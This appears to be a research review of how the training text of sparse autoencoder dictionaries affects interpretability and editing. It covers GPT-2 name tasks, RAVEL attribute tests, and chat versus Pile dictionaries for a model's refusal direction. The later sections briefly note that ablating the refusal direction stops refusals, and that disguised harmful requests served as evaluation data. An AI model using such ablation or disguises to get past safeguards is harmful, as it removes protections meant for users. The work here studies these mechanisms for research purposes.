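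The last test measures interpretability. For each latent, the researchers look for a simple property that picks out the same prompts that activate it, such as "the indirect object is Mary" or "the subject is a female name". They score the match with $F_1$, which combines precision (the fraction of prompts activating the latent that have the property) and recall (the fraction of prompts with the property that activate the latent). An $F_1$ of 0.8 means that both are at least two thirds. A property can also cover a group of names, up to 10 for task dictionaries and up to 30 for web-text ones.

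### How the two sets of dictionaries differed

The two sets differed in several ways besides the training text. These are the settings for the standard (L1-penalized) autoencoders in the original experiments.

| | Task dictionaries | Web-text dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training data at each location | 20,000 task prompts, repeated many times | 250 million activations from OpenWebText |
| Latents | 1,024 | 8,192 |
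| Active latents per activation | below 25 for most, on task prompts | 2 to 12 for most, on web text |
| Latents that were dead after training | no figure given | 20% to 90%, depending on location |
| Choice of L1 penalty | four values tried at each location | one default value, changed where results were poor |

A task dictionary can use all 1,024 of its latents for a task that the averaged dictionary describes with fewer than 500 vectors. A web-text dictionary has eight times as many latents, but they have to cover everything the head does on web text, and only some of them respond to the task's prompts. The competition for latents described in the previous section therefore favours the task dictionary.

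The table also shows that the two kinds of dictionary differed in more than their training data. Makelov and colleagues trained fewer web-text dictionaries because each one took more resources to train, so the task dictionaries were tuned more. Sparsity also differed and seems to matter, since web-text dictionaries with fewer active latents generally did better on the task's tests, even when they reconstructed web text worse. Someone who chose a web-text dictionary by its reconstruction quality could easily have picked a poor one for this task.

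### Reconstruction on the circuit

The task dictionaries clearly beat the web-text dictionaries on sufficiency and necessity. In May 2024, Makelov and colleagues described the task dictionaries as significantly, but not catastrophically, worse than the averaged vectors, and the web-text dictionaries as notably worse than the task dictionaries. In the final version, they describe the task dictionaries as good on this test and still rate the web-text dictionaries as poor. Both versions make this comparison only for standard autoencoders.

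The researchers hypothesize that task prompts match the task better than web text does. The experiment can't confirm this because the dictionaries also differed in tuning and size, but the direction of the result is what the frequency argument predicts. At many locations, replacing activations with the web-text dictionaries' reconstructions preserved between 40% and 90% of the model's performance on OpenWebText, measured against replacing the activations with their average. However, the reconstructions often lost the information needed for this particular task.

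### Editing with a few latents in May 2024

In the first edition, the search could exchange 2, 4 or 6 latents in the task dictionaries. This was enough to edit the order and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but it took more latents than it did averaged vectors. The most successful edits also removed more weight than the corresponding edits with averages, though they did not overwrite the activation. Edits to the subject were uninformative, for the reason given above, except at the queries of the name mover heads, where the task dictionaries failed.

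Dictionaries trained on web text did much worse. The edit often had to exchange 32 or more latents to have a statistically significant effect, and the weight removed sometimes approached 1. In the final version, Makelov and colleagues add that even 32 latents were sometimes not enough.

At some locations, the web-text dictionaries may have lost the attribute altogether instead of spreading it over many latents. If a dictionary has at most 12 latents active on a task prompt, as most had on web text, the base and counterfactual activations together have at most 24, so a budget of 32 would cover them all. Swapping every active latent replaces the whole reconstruction. If that edit still fails, the attribute must be in the reconstruction error, which the edit leaves in place. The poor reconstruction scores fit this explanation, but the paper doesn't investigate it, and more latents may have been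 active on task prompts than on web text.

#### A control with random directions

A flexible search over a large dictionary might succeed even with arbitrary directions. To check, the researchers froze the decoder directions of task dictionaries at their random initial values and trained only the encoder and the offsets. The autoencoder therefore had to approximate activations as sparse sums of random vectors.

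The frozen dictionaries did much worse than ordinary task dictionaries, so the learned directions contributed to performance. This gap was not seen in the RAVEL-based test, where Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders did well.

In the May 2024 edition, Makelov and colleagues found that the frozen task dictionaries, which have random directions and an encoder fitted to the task, performed on par with the web-text dictionaries at editing these three attributes. The directions learned from 250 million web activations therefore gave no visible benefit on this test. This doesn't show that those directions were random, because the frozen dictionaries had the advantage of an encoder trained on the task's own prompts.

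### Better training and different activation rules

The researchers then went back to the task dictionaries because they hadn't tuned them much. They trained new ones for 2,000 passes over the task data, reinitialising dead latents twice and lowering the learning rate to zero over the last quarter of training. They saved 14 versions of each dictionary along the way and took more care to choose ones that were good for control.

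They also tried the gated and top-k rules for deciding which latents are active. For the standard and gated dictionaries, they tried four strengths of L1 penalty. The strongest left about 3 or 4 latents active per prompt, and the weakest left 20 to 30. For top-k, they tried 3, 6, 12 and 24 active latents.

When an edit removed one latent and added another, the standard task dictionaries were still markedly worse than the averaged vectors. The gated dictionaries were competitive with the averaged vectors, and the top-k dictionaries especially so. The standard dictionaries barely improved when the search could exchange more than two latents. Makelov and colleagues plot edit accuracy against edit magnitude for the main comparison but give no figures for it in the text, which describes the result no more precisely than "competitive".

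The top-k result benefited from prior knowledge of the task. For the control test, the researchers set the number of active latents to 3 because the averaged dictionary also has three active vectors, one per attribute. Someone training a dictionary on a new task without knowing how many variables it involves would have to guess this number, and sparsity seems to matter a lot for editing.

The search also has an advantage over the averages, because it can remove Mary with a different latent on each prompt, while the averaging edit uses the same vector every time. So equal edit accuracy doesn't mean that the dictionary contains a latent for Mary.

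### Choosing latents by what they seem to mean

To test whether the latents' apparent meanings are a reliable guide, Makelov and colleagues repeated the edits without the search. To change Mary to Kate, they removed the active latent with the highest $F_1$ score for "the indirect object is Mary" and added the one with the highest score for Kate. Because the ranking is the same for all prompts, this method is closer to how people hope to use a dictionary.

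The gated and top-k dictionaries came closer to the averaged vectors when the researchers chose latents by search rather than by $F_1$ score. The researchers describe the loss from using $F_1$ as small for standard task dictionaries, but those performed worse to begin with. With web-text dictionaries, the researchers again had to exchange many latents, whichever way they chose them.

The web-text dictionaries did reasonably well at detection, in the sense of the previous section, but badly at control. Both the web-text and task dictionaries had plenty of latents with clear meanings, many with $F_1$ scores above 0.8. The researchers found the interpretable latents in the two kinds qualitatively similar. These latents also matched what each head does. For instance, latents at the name movers' outputs mostly stood for particular indirect objects, while those at the queries stood for the order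 of the names. In the task dictionaries, keeping only latents with an $F_1$ of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance.

Two latents from the output of one name mover head suggest how this can happen. One is active for a single name, Ashley, with an $F_1$ of 0.95. The other is active for 23 names, including Elijah, Emily, Eric and Elizabeth but also Andrew and Dave, with an $F_1$ of 0.86. On web text, it fires just before words that begin with E. It must come from a web-text dictionary, because only those dictionaries could have a group of more than 10 names as an interpretation. The latent makes sense for web text, where words beginning with E are common and any one first name is rare. But it is active for both Emily and Eric, so exchanging it does little to turn one into the other, and other latents would have to make that change.

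Makelov and colleagues think that both kinds of dictionary tend to work this way. Of the decompositions they considered, the closest match to what the autoencoders had learned assigns each latent a small group of names. The groups overlap, so a combination of latents identifies the name. If each name belongs to two groups, changing Mary to Kate means removing two latents and adding two, which exceeds a budget of two.

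Dictionaries trained on the task did not always learn clean latents for every attribute. At one name mover head, they found latents for most indirect objects but few subjects, and they split the two possible orders of the names across ten or more latents.

### No web-text dictionary with the better rules

The abstract of the final edition says that gated and top-k autoencoders are competitive with the averaged vectors. This holds only for dictionaries trained on the task, a limit the abstract doesn't state even though it also mentions dictionaries trained on OpenWebText. All of the OpenWebText dictionaries that Makelov and colleagues describe for GPT-2 Small use the standard rule with an L1 penalty, and the plot behind the claim covers only task dictionaries.

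The study does include top-k dictionaries trained on general text, but for a different model and task. The model has 4 layers and 33 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each prompt describes a child who loves an animal and a sport, which are the two attributes, and ends with "really loved both". The dictionaries were trained on the same stories as the model, had 8,192 or 16,384 latents, and kept 32 or 64 active.

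Averaged vectors worked well. When they changed the animal, the model ranked the new animal above the other animals on 73% of prompts, compared with 77.1% when the counterfactual activation replaced the original. It still ranked the right sport first on 82.8%, close to its usual 85.5%. Exchanging 2, 4, 6 or 8 latents in the top-k dictionaries had less effect, so a better rule did not make a dictionary trained on general text match the averaged vectors. But there was no task dictionary for the same model to compare, and 8 exchanges is few when 32 or 64 latents are active.

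A standard task dictionary did well in another side experiment. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. The researchers trained standard dictionaries only on these prompts, at the outputs of seven attention heads, and used them to edit the starting year. Exchanging two latents gave the same prediction as the counterfactual activations 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit.

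| Model and task | Training text | Activation rule | Editing with a few latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | Task prompts | Standard | Markedly worse than averages |
| GPT-2 Small, names | Task prompts | Gated or top-k | Competitive with averages, using two latents |
| GPT-2 Small, names | OpenWebText | Standard | Often needs 32 or more latents, and can still fail |
| GPT-2 Small, names | OpenWebText | Gated or top-k | No dictionary described |
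| GPT-2 Small, years | Task prompts | Standard | 90% agreement, using two latents |
| TinyStories model, animals and sports | Pre-training stories | Top-k | Below averages with up to eight latents |

The empty fourth row matters most because the best task dictionaries differ from the web-text dictionaries in both the text and the rule, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the text. The fair comparison is between the standard dictionaries in the first and third rows. Task data helped there, but not enough to match the averages, and the two sets of dictionaries still differed in size and tuning.

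### How far the results carry

GPT-2 Small was already old in 2024, and its attention head activations have only 64 dimensions, far fewer than the layer activations that most recent dictionaries are trained on have. The side experiments used the same model or a smaller one. The study does not show that 20,000 prompts would be enough for a large model, where a task may involve many more variables.

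The prompts are also unusually uniform. Only the names, objects and places change within the two training templates, so the dictionary has little else to represent, which makes the task an ideal case for training on narrow data. Real questions on one subject would vary in wording, length and topic, and a dictionary would have to represent that variation too. Makelov and colleagues call the dependence on templates a major limitation, and they describe even their additional tasks as somewhat contrived.

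The last difficulty is that the researchers chose the attributes in advance, which they could do only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the circuit. The control test builds its counterfactual prompts from these attributes, so a dictionary could score lower for splitting the model's computation in a different but equally valid way. The reconstruction test avoids this problem because it uses no attributes, and the web-text dictionaries did badly on it too.

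## Dictionaries trained on sentences about entities: the RAVEL tests

Makelov and colleagues trained their task dictionaries on prompts that differed in only a few words. Huang and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 2 7B, and ordinary Wikipedia sentences, chosen because each mentions a city, a verb or some other entity under study. Their dictionaries scored well below distributed alignment search (DAS), and probably no better than an edit that changes nothing. That counts against the idea that training on relevant text is enough, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the text helped.

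### Five kinds of entity, 23 attributes

RAVEL covers five types of entity, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
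| Physical object | 563 | 60 | biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

Some attributes are harder to separate than others. A city's country determines its continent, but not the other way round. Latitude and longitude are mostly unrelated, but their values look alike because both are numbers.

The dataset has two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt, such as "Paris is in the continent of", is meant to be completed with the value of an attribute. Some attribute prompts use a data format with fields for city and continent, and some begin with solved examples. An entity prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", only mentions the entity. Huang and colleagues drew the entity prompts from Wikipedia. The base input is always an attribute prompt, while the source input can be of either kind.

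For Llama 2 7B, RAVEL keeps the entities and templates on which the model did best. This leaves 2,800 entities, including 800 cities, and the model's average accuracy is 94–97% for each entity type. RAVEL splits the data in two ways. The entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing, with the same templates throughout, so a method has to work on entities it has not seen. The context split divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same, so a method has to work on new wordings.

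### 100,000 sentences for each entity type

For each entity type, Huang and colleagues sampled 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, each mentioning an entity from the training set. They ran Llama 2 7B on the sentences and recorded the 4,096-dimensional activation at the last token of the entity's name, using layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other types. They then trained a standard autoencoder with 16,384 latents on these activations. To choose latents for each attribute, they used the L1-penalised linear classifier described earlier, with a separately tuned penalty strength.

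By the frequency argument, this text is favourable for training a dictionary. Every activation in the city dictionary's training data comes from the name of a city, so every one can encode a country. The dataset has 158 countries, so each country appears on average in one of every 158 activations, far more often than in web text.

However, the sentences make each city more common as well as its country. With at most 800 training cities, the dictionary has at least 20 latents for each one. A latent that represents only Paris would reconstruct Paris's activation well, but it would encode the country, language and latitude together, so swapping it would change all three. The training set is also small for a dictionary of this size, with about six activations per latent, compared with about 20 for the task dictionaries of Makelov and colleagues.

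### Scores close to those of no edit

The scores below are percentages that average cause and isolation over all attributes and entity types. The two masks select from raw neurons.

| Method | What it learns from | Unseen entities | Unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the full activation | nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | activations | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse dictionary | activations | 48.6 | 46.8 |
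| Adversarial linear probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | counterfactual pairs | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask over neurons | counterfactual pairs | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | counterfactual pairs | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | counterfactual pairs | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The dictionary scores about 8 to 10 points below DAS and 11.5 to 19 points below multi-task DAS. It beats full replacement, which is a weak baseline. In the invented example with ten pairs of cities, full replacement scored 50 because the target attribute always changed. Here it scores about 40, presumably because one token's activation at one layer doesn't always carry the whole answer.

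An edit that changes nothing is a stronger baseline. Llama 2 answers about 95% of these prompts correctly, so this baseline would have an isolation score of about 95 and a cause score close to zero. The two would average about 48, or a little more if some pairs share a value. Huang and colleagues don't report this baseline, but if the estimate is right, the dictionary's scores of 48.6 and 46.8 show no benefit from editing its latents.

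The scores for unseen cities show how this happens.

| Attribute | Dictionary: cause | Dictionary: isolation | Multi-task DAS: cause | Multi-task DAS: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 17.4 | 92.1 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 21.2 | 93.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Time zone | 13.6 | 91.1 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

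For five of the six attributes, exchanging the chosen latents rarely changed any of the model's answers, including the one it was supposed to change. The tuning may have encouraged this, because Huang and colleagues kept the settings with the highest average score, and a set of latents that does almost nothing can score highest if no set separates an attribute from the rest. For the sixth, country, the exchange usually changed the answer as intended, but it also changed or spoiled most of the other answers.

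The overall averages understate the gap on cities, where the dictionary scored 52.8 and multi-task DAS 73.4. The averages are closer because of verbs. On unseen verbs, the dictionary scored 48.1 and multi-task DAS only 49.5. Almost every verb has its own definition and past tense, so what a method learns from one half of the verbs may not help much with the other half.

### What the gap can't tell us about the text

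The entity sentences put the variables into nearly every training activation, but the dictionary still scored well below DAS. Relevant text was therefore not enough for this dictionary with this way of choosing latents. The experiment can't show whether the text helped at all, because Huang and colleagues did not train a dictionary on general web text for the same layers of Llama 2 7B. Such a dictionary might also have scored 48, or it might have scored 42, in which case the entity sentences would have been a considerable improvement.

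The training sentences also differ from the test prompts. Llama 2's activation at "Paris" depends only on the text up to that point, so in "Paris is in the continent of", the words after "Paris" cannot affect it. But if the prompt first states that Toronto is in Canada, the model can already predict at "Paris" that a country will be needed, and its activation there may reflect this. Wikipedia sentences seldom set up a question in this way, so the dictionary has to encode some activations of a kind that was rare in its training data.

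Huang and colleagues did fit one unsupervised method to RAVEL's own training prompts. For each entity type, they used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. They chose among the directions with the same kind of classifier, and the result was about the same as replacing the full activation. The classifier largely kept the directions with the most variation, however many it kept. Training on the right prompts evidently doesn't help a method that finds only directions of large variation. Sparse dictionaries have a different training objective, so this result is weak evidence about how one would do if trained on the same prompts.

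The classifier also puts the dictionary at a disadvantage, because it selects latents by what they predict. Guo and colleagues' results on Gemma 2 9B suggest that this can go badly wrong. A mask trained on the same counterfactual pairs as DAS might have found better latents in the same dictionary.

The autoencoder also loses whatever it fails to reconstruct, and Huang and colleagues did not add this error back. The other methods in the comparison lose nothing, because they either use the raw neurons or rotate the activation. Their description of the autoencoder gives neither its L0 nor its reconstruction error, so it's hard to say how much this affected the results. The occupation scores suggest that it mattered. When the target was an unseen occupation's duty, the exchange transferred the duty only 4% of the time but still broke nearly a third of the other answers (isolation was 68.9). This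 looks more like damage to the activation than a transfer of the wrong attribute.

### Four open dictionaries for GPT-2 Small

Chaudhary and Geiger removed one of these disadvantages by choosing latents with a learned mask. They tested four public GPT-2 Small dictionaries, which they describe as general-purpose, on the country and continent of 40 cities. To help the dictionaries, they used only cities with single-token names and drew the training and test pairs from the same 40 cities. Because GPT-2 Small is a weak model, they began each prompt with five solved examples.

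Besides OpenAI's and Bloom's dictionaries, the comparison includes two from Apollo Research. Training for both also penalises changes in the model's output when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and training for one penalises changes in later layers' activations as well. The scores are for layer 1, with the country as the target.

| What the mask chooses from | Country changes | Continent stays | Average |
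|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| OpenAI, top-k | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Bloom, standard | 49 | 36 | 43 |
| Apollo, output loss | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| Apollo, output and later-layer loss | 86 | 33 | 59 |
| DAS directions | 94 | 93 | 94 |

With OpenAI's dictionary, when the target was the country, the country changed almost every time, but the mask exchanged about 70% of the active latents, so most of the city's representation changed too. When the target was the continent, the mask exchanged only about a third of the active latents. The country stayed the same 97% of the time, but the continent was correct only 49% of the time. The mask did not isolate a small group of latents that changed one attribute without changing the other.

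At layer 5 the order was similar. Neurons averaged 73 for the country, OpenAI's dictionary 70, Bloom's 64 and the two Apollo dictionaries 44 each, while DAS stayed at 94. At layer 1, the second Apollo dictionary preserved 1% or less of the model's knowledge of the cities when its reconstruction replaced the activation, yet exchanging its latents gave the right country 86% of the time. This difference is hard to explain, and Chaudhary and Geiger don't account for it, so that row deserves some caution.

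Better selection therefore didn't fix these dictionaries' poor results. The paper's results can't show whether training on different text would have, because the dictionaries differ in their activation rules, losses and makers, and none was trained specifically on text about cities.

### The same data with seven training methods

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compare training methods more fairly in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. They trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven types, with between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens of the Pile in the same order, so differences between the types can't come from the text.

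Karvonen and colleagues' version of RAVEL uses Gemma 2 2B and two kinds of entity: cities, with country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, with country of birth, field and gender. For each attribute, they train a mask over the latents on 7,000 examples, half for changing the target attribute and half for leaving the others unchanged, and test it on another 3,000. DAS directions combined with a learned mask, trained for longer, reach 87%.

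These tests leave out the reconstruction error because adding it back lowered the average score, often by about 2 points. That drop would be expected if the error still contains some information about the base city's country. The dictionaries would then be missing part of the variable, and adding the error back would restore that part when the intervention is trying to replace it.

Karvonen and colleagues plot the RAVEL scores for each type of dictionary without listing the numbers, but they report that Matryoshka dictionaries did best at the usual L0 of roughly 40 to 200 and standard ReLU dictionaries did worst. Scores also rose with L0, and the best ones tended to come at an L0 above 400. They suggest that a very sparse dictionary has to pack several concepts into each active latent, which makes it harder to change one concept alone. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which introduces another type of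 dictionary, likewise reports that some rivals match its RAVEL score only at an L0 above 1,000, which is too many latents to be much help to a person trying to understand an activation.

Changing the training loss doesn't always change the RAVEL score. The penalty against absorption in *C²R* reduced absorption but left the score about the same.

The best source of RAVEL scores is Chanin (2026), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which audits six of the SAEBench tests. On Gemma Scope, a set of open general-purpose dictionaries that Google trained for Gemma 2, the RAVEL average was 70.6 with 65,000 latents and 69.6 with 16,000. The average hardly changed when Chanin repeated the test with new random seeds. The cause and isolation scores that make up the average varied much more, by nearly 2 points, presumably because the mask can raise one while lowering the other.

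Chanin also shuffled a dictionary's decoder, so that each latent was paired with another latent's direction. This reduced the score from 69.7 to 29.0, and a random dictionary with the same L0 scored 29.1. Both are far below the 50 or so that an edit with no effect would score, probably because a broken reconstruction replaces the model's activation and changes answers that should have stayed the same. This version of RAVEL therefore measures reconstruction as well as control. That would also explain why Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on a similar editing test. Those autoencoders had learned to reconstruct around their random parts, which Chanin's broken dictionaries had not been trained to do.

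### Three tests that don't share a scale

A dictionary trained on web text scores about 70 and one trained on entity sentences scores about 48, but too much else differs between the tests to conclude that training on entity sentences lowered the score.

| | Huang and colleagues | Chaudhary and Geiger | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B |
| Dictionary's training text | 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type | general text | general text |
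| Attributes tested | 23, over five entity types | 2, for cities | 6, for cities and laureates |
| How latents are chosen | linear classifier | learned mask | learned mask |
| Test cases | unseen entities or unseen templates | new pairs of the same 40 cities | 3,000 separate examples |
| Dictionary score | 48.6 and 46.8 | 43 to 73 at layer 1 | about 70 (Gemma Scope) |
| Best supervised score | 60.1 and 65.6 | about 95 | 87 |

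The methods in the last row, which are based on DAS and use no dictionary, score from 60 to 95 depending on the test. A 20-point difference between two dictionaries on different tests could therefore come entirely from the tests. The range is narrower for cities alone, but multi-task DAS still scores only 73.4 on unseen cities in Llama 2.

Dividing each dictionary's score by the best supervised score wouldn't solve the problem, because the tests also have different floors. With only two attributes and 40 cities, many exchanges leave the right continent in place by chance. Chaudhary and Geiger plot the score of an empty edit, but the other two papers don't report one.

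Measuring what the entity sentences contribute would require training two dictionaries of the same size and type at the same layer of one model, one on web text and one on sentences about entities, and choosing the latents in both with the same mask. A third dictionary could learn from the attribute prompts themselves, as Makelov and colleagues' task dictionaries did for names. Huang and colleagues already had these prompts, and their 90 city templates after filtering would give the dictionary much more varied wording than the two training templates in the name task.

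## Dictionaries trained on a domain: chat and medical text

The RAVEL tests did not include two dictionaries that differed only in their training text. In November 2024, four researchers trained such a pair, one on chat logs and the other on the Pile, for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. They compared how well each dictionary represented the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that this direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Removing it stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

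The chat dictionary represented the direction far better. In later tests on larger models, chat text also helped, but dictionaries were still not competitive with simple supervised methods.

### Two dictionaries for one chat model

The researchers trained both dictionaries with identical settings, as standard ReLU autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, on 400 million tokens of activations from the model's middle layer. The chat logs came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and various chatbots. The researchers put each Pile passage into Qwen's chat format, as if a user had sent it, so both training sets used the format, but only the chat logs consisted of real requests and replies.

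The researchers first tested each dictionary on 20 texts of each kind. The last column shows how much the model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the activation.

| Dictionary's training text | Test text | L0 | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Chat logs | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| Pile | Chat logs | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| Chat logs | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |
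| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |

Each dictionary did better on its own kind of text and used fewer active latents there. The gap in variance explained on chat logs was only about six points, so a reader who saw only this table might consider the Pile dictionary good enough for a chat model.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

To get the refusal direction $r$, the researchers took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations at the last token of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They then passed the same activations through a dictionary and repeated the subtraction. The decoder's constant offset cancels, which leaves

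$$\hat r=\sum_j\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{harmful}}[f_j]-\mathbb E_{\text{harmless}}[f_j]\Big)\,d_j .$$

Each latent contributes to the reconstructed direction $\hat r$ according to how much more strongly it fires on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The relative error $\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2/\lVert r\rVert^2$ is 0 if the dictionary preserves the direction perfectly and 1 if it loses the direction completely. The chat dictionary had a much lower error, and its reconstruction had a higher cosine similarity with the original direction.

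A good reconstruction could still require hundreds of latents. To test this, the researchers kept only the $k$ latents with the largest coefficients in the sum and refitted those coefficients to approximate $r$ as closely as possible. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to approximate $r$ better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did.

The latents with the largest coefficients suggest why. In the chat dictionary, the top two fired at the end of harmful requests and the third at the end of harmless ones. In the Pile dictionary, the top latent often fired at the end of a chatbot's reply, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent harm in general, since it fired on words such as "bomb" wherever they occurred in a request. The researchers attribute this to frequency, because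 text that mentions harm is common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare. They call their interpretations of the latents shallow.

In a steering check, removing the direction of the best-matching latent reduced refusals more with the chat dictionary than with the Pile dictionary. This tests only the half of control that the cause score measures. The researchers read some of the resulting answers to make sure the model still worked, but left measuring the effect on its other abilities to future work.

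### Chat text or chat model

The chat dictionary might have done well because it learned from a model that refuses requests, and not because it was trained on chat text. To test this, the researchers trained two more dictionaries with the same tokens and settings, but on activations from Qwen's base model, the version before chat training. They again tried to reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction.

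The base-model dictionary trained on chat logs reconstructed the direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile. It also had a latent closer to the direction than any in the Pile dictionary. For this direction, the training text mattered more than the model version. Another dictionary for the same chat model, trained only on users' instructions (about 100 million tokens, with no replies), also reconstructed the direction better than the Pile dictionary.

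This is the cleanest evidence so far that training text can determine whether a dictionary represents a variable, but it comes from one model with half a billion parameters. The researchers trained one dictionary on each combination of text and model, with a single sparsity penalty and random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. They also used only standard autoencoders. Top-k and gated rules considerably changed the results for name prompts in GPT-2 Small, but the researchers didn't test whether a top-k dictionary trained on the Pile would have done better here.

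### Dictionaries trained before the model learned to chat

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that a dictionary trained on a base model mostly still works after the model's chat training, which would reduce the need for chat data. They propose that chat training creates few new features and mainly changes when the existing ones fire.

Galichin and colleagues trained top-k dictionaries with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They used 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a large general text collection. Replacing this text with chat logs raised the share of variance that the dictionaries failed to explain by about 5%, and replacing the base model with its chat version added another 2–3%. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little explained variance, which the researchers attribute to the large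 amount of conversation in Qwen's original training data.

Changing the text mattered more than changing the model, as in the smaller Qwen experiment. Galichin and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the chat models and chat logs. These reconstructed chat activations better than the base-model dictionaries in every case, despite training on a quarter as many tokens. Base-model dictionaries therefore still apply to chat models, but with extra reconstruction error that training on chat data can reduce.

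The evidence for drift comes from the 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth, on which the base and chat models' activations have a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the dictionary captures some of what changed. Of the latents active for either model, only 10–50% were active for both.

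They then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For each latent of the base-model dictionary, they measured how much more strongly it fires on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They ranked the latents by this difference, once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's. Only five latents were in the top 64 of both rankings. For each ranking, they approximated the chat model's refusal direction with a weighted sum of the best latents.

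| Latents used | Cosine, ranked on the chat model | Cosine, ranked on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Even with 64 latents, the sum leaves about 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained, but removing the sum from the chat model's activations reduced refusals about as much as removing the true direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests. The sum built from the base model's ranking had much weaker effects. These interventions show that some of the base-model dictionary's latents can control refusal when combined, but they don't test whether other behaviour stays the same.

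Galichin and colleagues present this as support for reusing base-model dictionaries, but a dictionary that spreads a variable over 64 latents has split it. One of the researchers on the small Qwen model had noticed the same splitting in Gemma 2 2B with a web-text dictionary, which prompted their study. Galichin and colleagues didn't repeat the refusal test with their chat-trained dictionaries, so their results are compatible with the claim that chat text gives a sparser representation. The base model may already have the directions that refusal relies on, while a web-text dictionary splits them across many latents.

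### Chat data and the gap with linear probes

In a March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used dictionaries to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a harder test than rebuilding a known direction. They compared the dictionaries with a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples and uses the whole activation.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from a public benchmark with ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests were disguised to get past a model's refusals. Some of the other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The 3,850 test examples came from other sources and used other disguises, so a classifier that had learned quirks of the training sources instead of harmful intent should do badly on them.

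The probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A classifier that used a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, it fit them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the probe on the other sources and disguises.

Smith and colleagues suspected that the dictionaries' training text was limiting their performance. Google had trained the released dictionaries on the chat model's activations, but the input was general text formatted as user messages, much like the Pile text in the small Qwen experiment. None of it contained the chat model's own replies. The team trained new dictionaries only on chat data, and separately trained the released ones further on chat data for a short time. The two approaches gave about equal improvements, and the short additional training closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

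Chat data therefore helped here too, but half the gap remained. When the sources and disguises changed, a linear probe trained on the dictionary's full reconstruction also did significantly worse than one trained on the activation itself. This probe could use every latent, so the choice of latents can't explain its lower score. The reconstruction must have lost information that matters for detecting harmful intent.

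The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments don't test whether a dictionary decomposes activations well. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not give better classifiers, because the experiments test whether classifiers that depend on a few understandable concepts generalise better, and that may be false. A DeepMind researcher replied that a large gap still suggests the dictionaries failed to find the right concept, either because harmful intent isn't a concept the model uses or because the dictionaries are bad. Marks's objection is stronger against the comparison with 20 latents than against the probe on the reconstruction, which isn't restricted to a few concepts.

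Dictionaries did help the DeepMind team find spurious formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without dictionaries spot such problems about as well. The DeepMind team cited its own results and several negative results from other groups when it lowered the priority of dictionary research.

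These results all concern classification, so the gap is evidence about detection and preservation, but it provides little evidence about whether chat-trained latents would do well in an interchange intervention.

### Four ways to add domain text

The four methods below add domain text in ways other than training or retraining a dictionary on chat logs. Only one has a published test in which researchers changed latents and measured the effect on an output.

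| Method | How the domain text enters | Kinds of test |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | The dictionary learns only from domain text | Reconstruction, interpretability |
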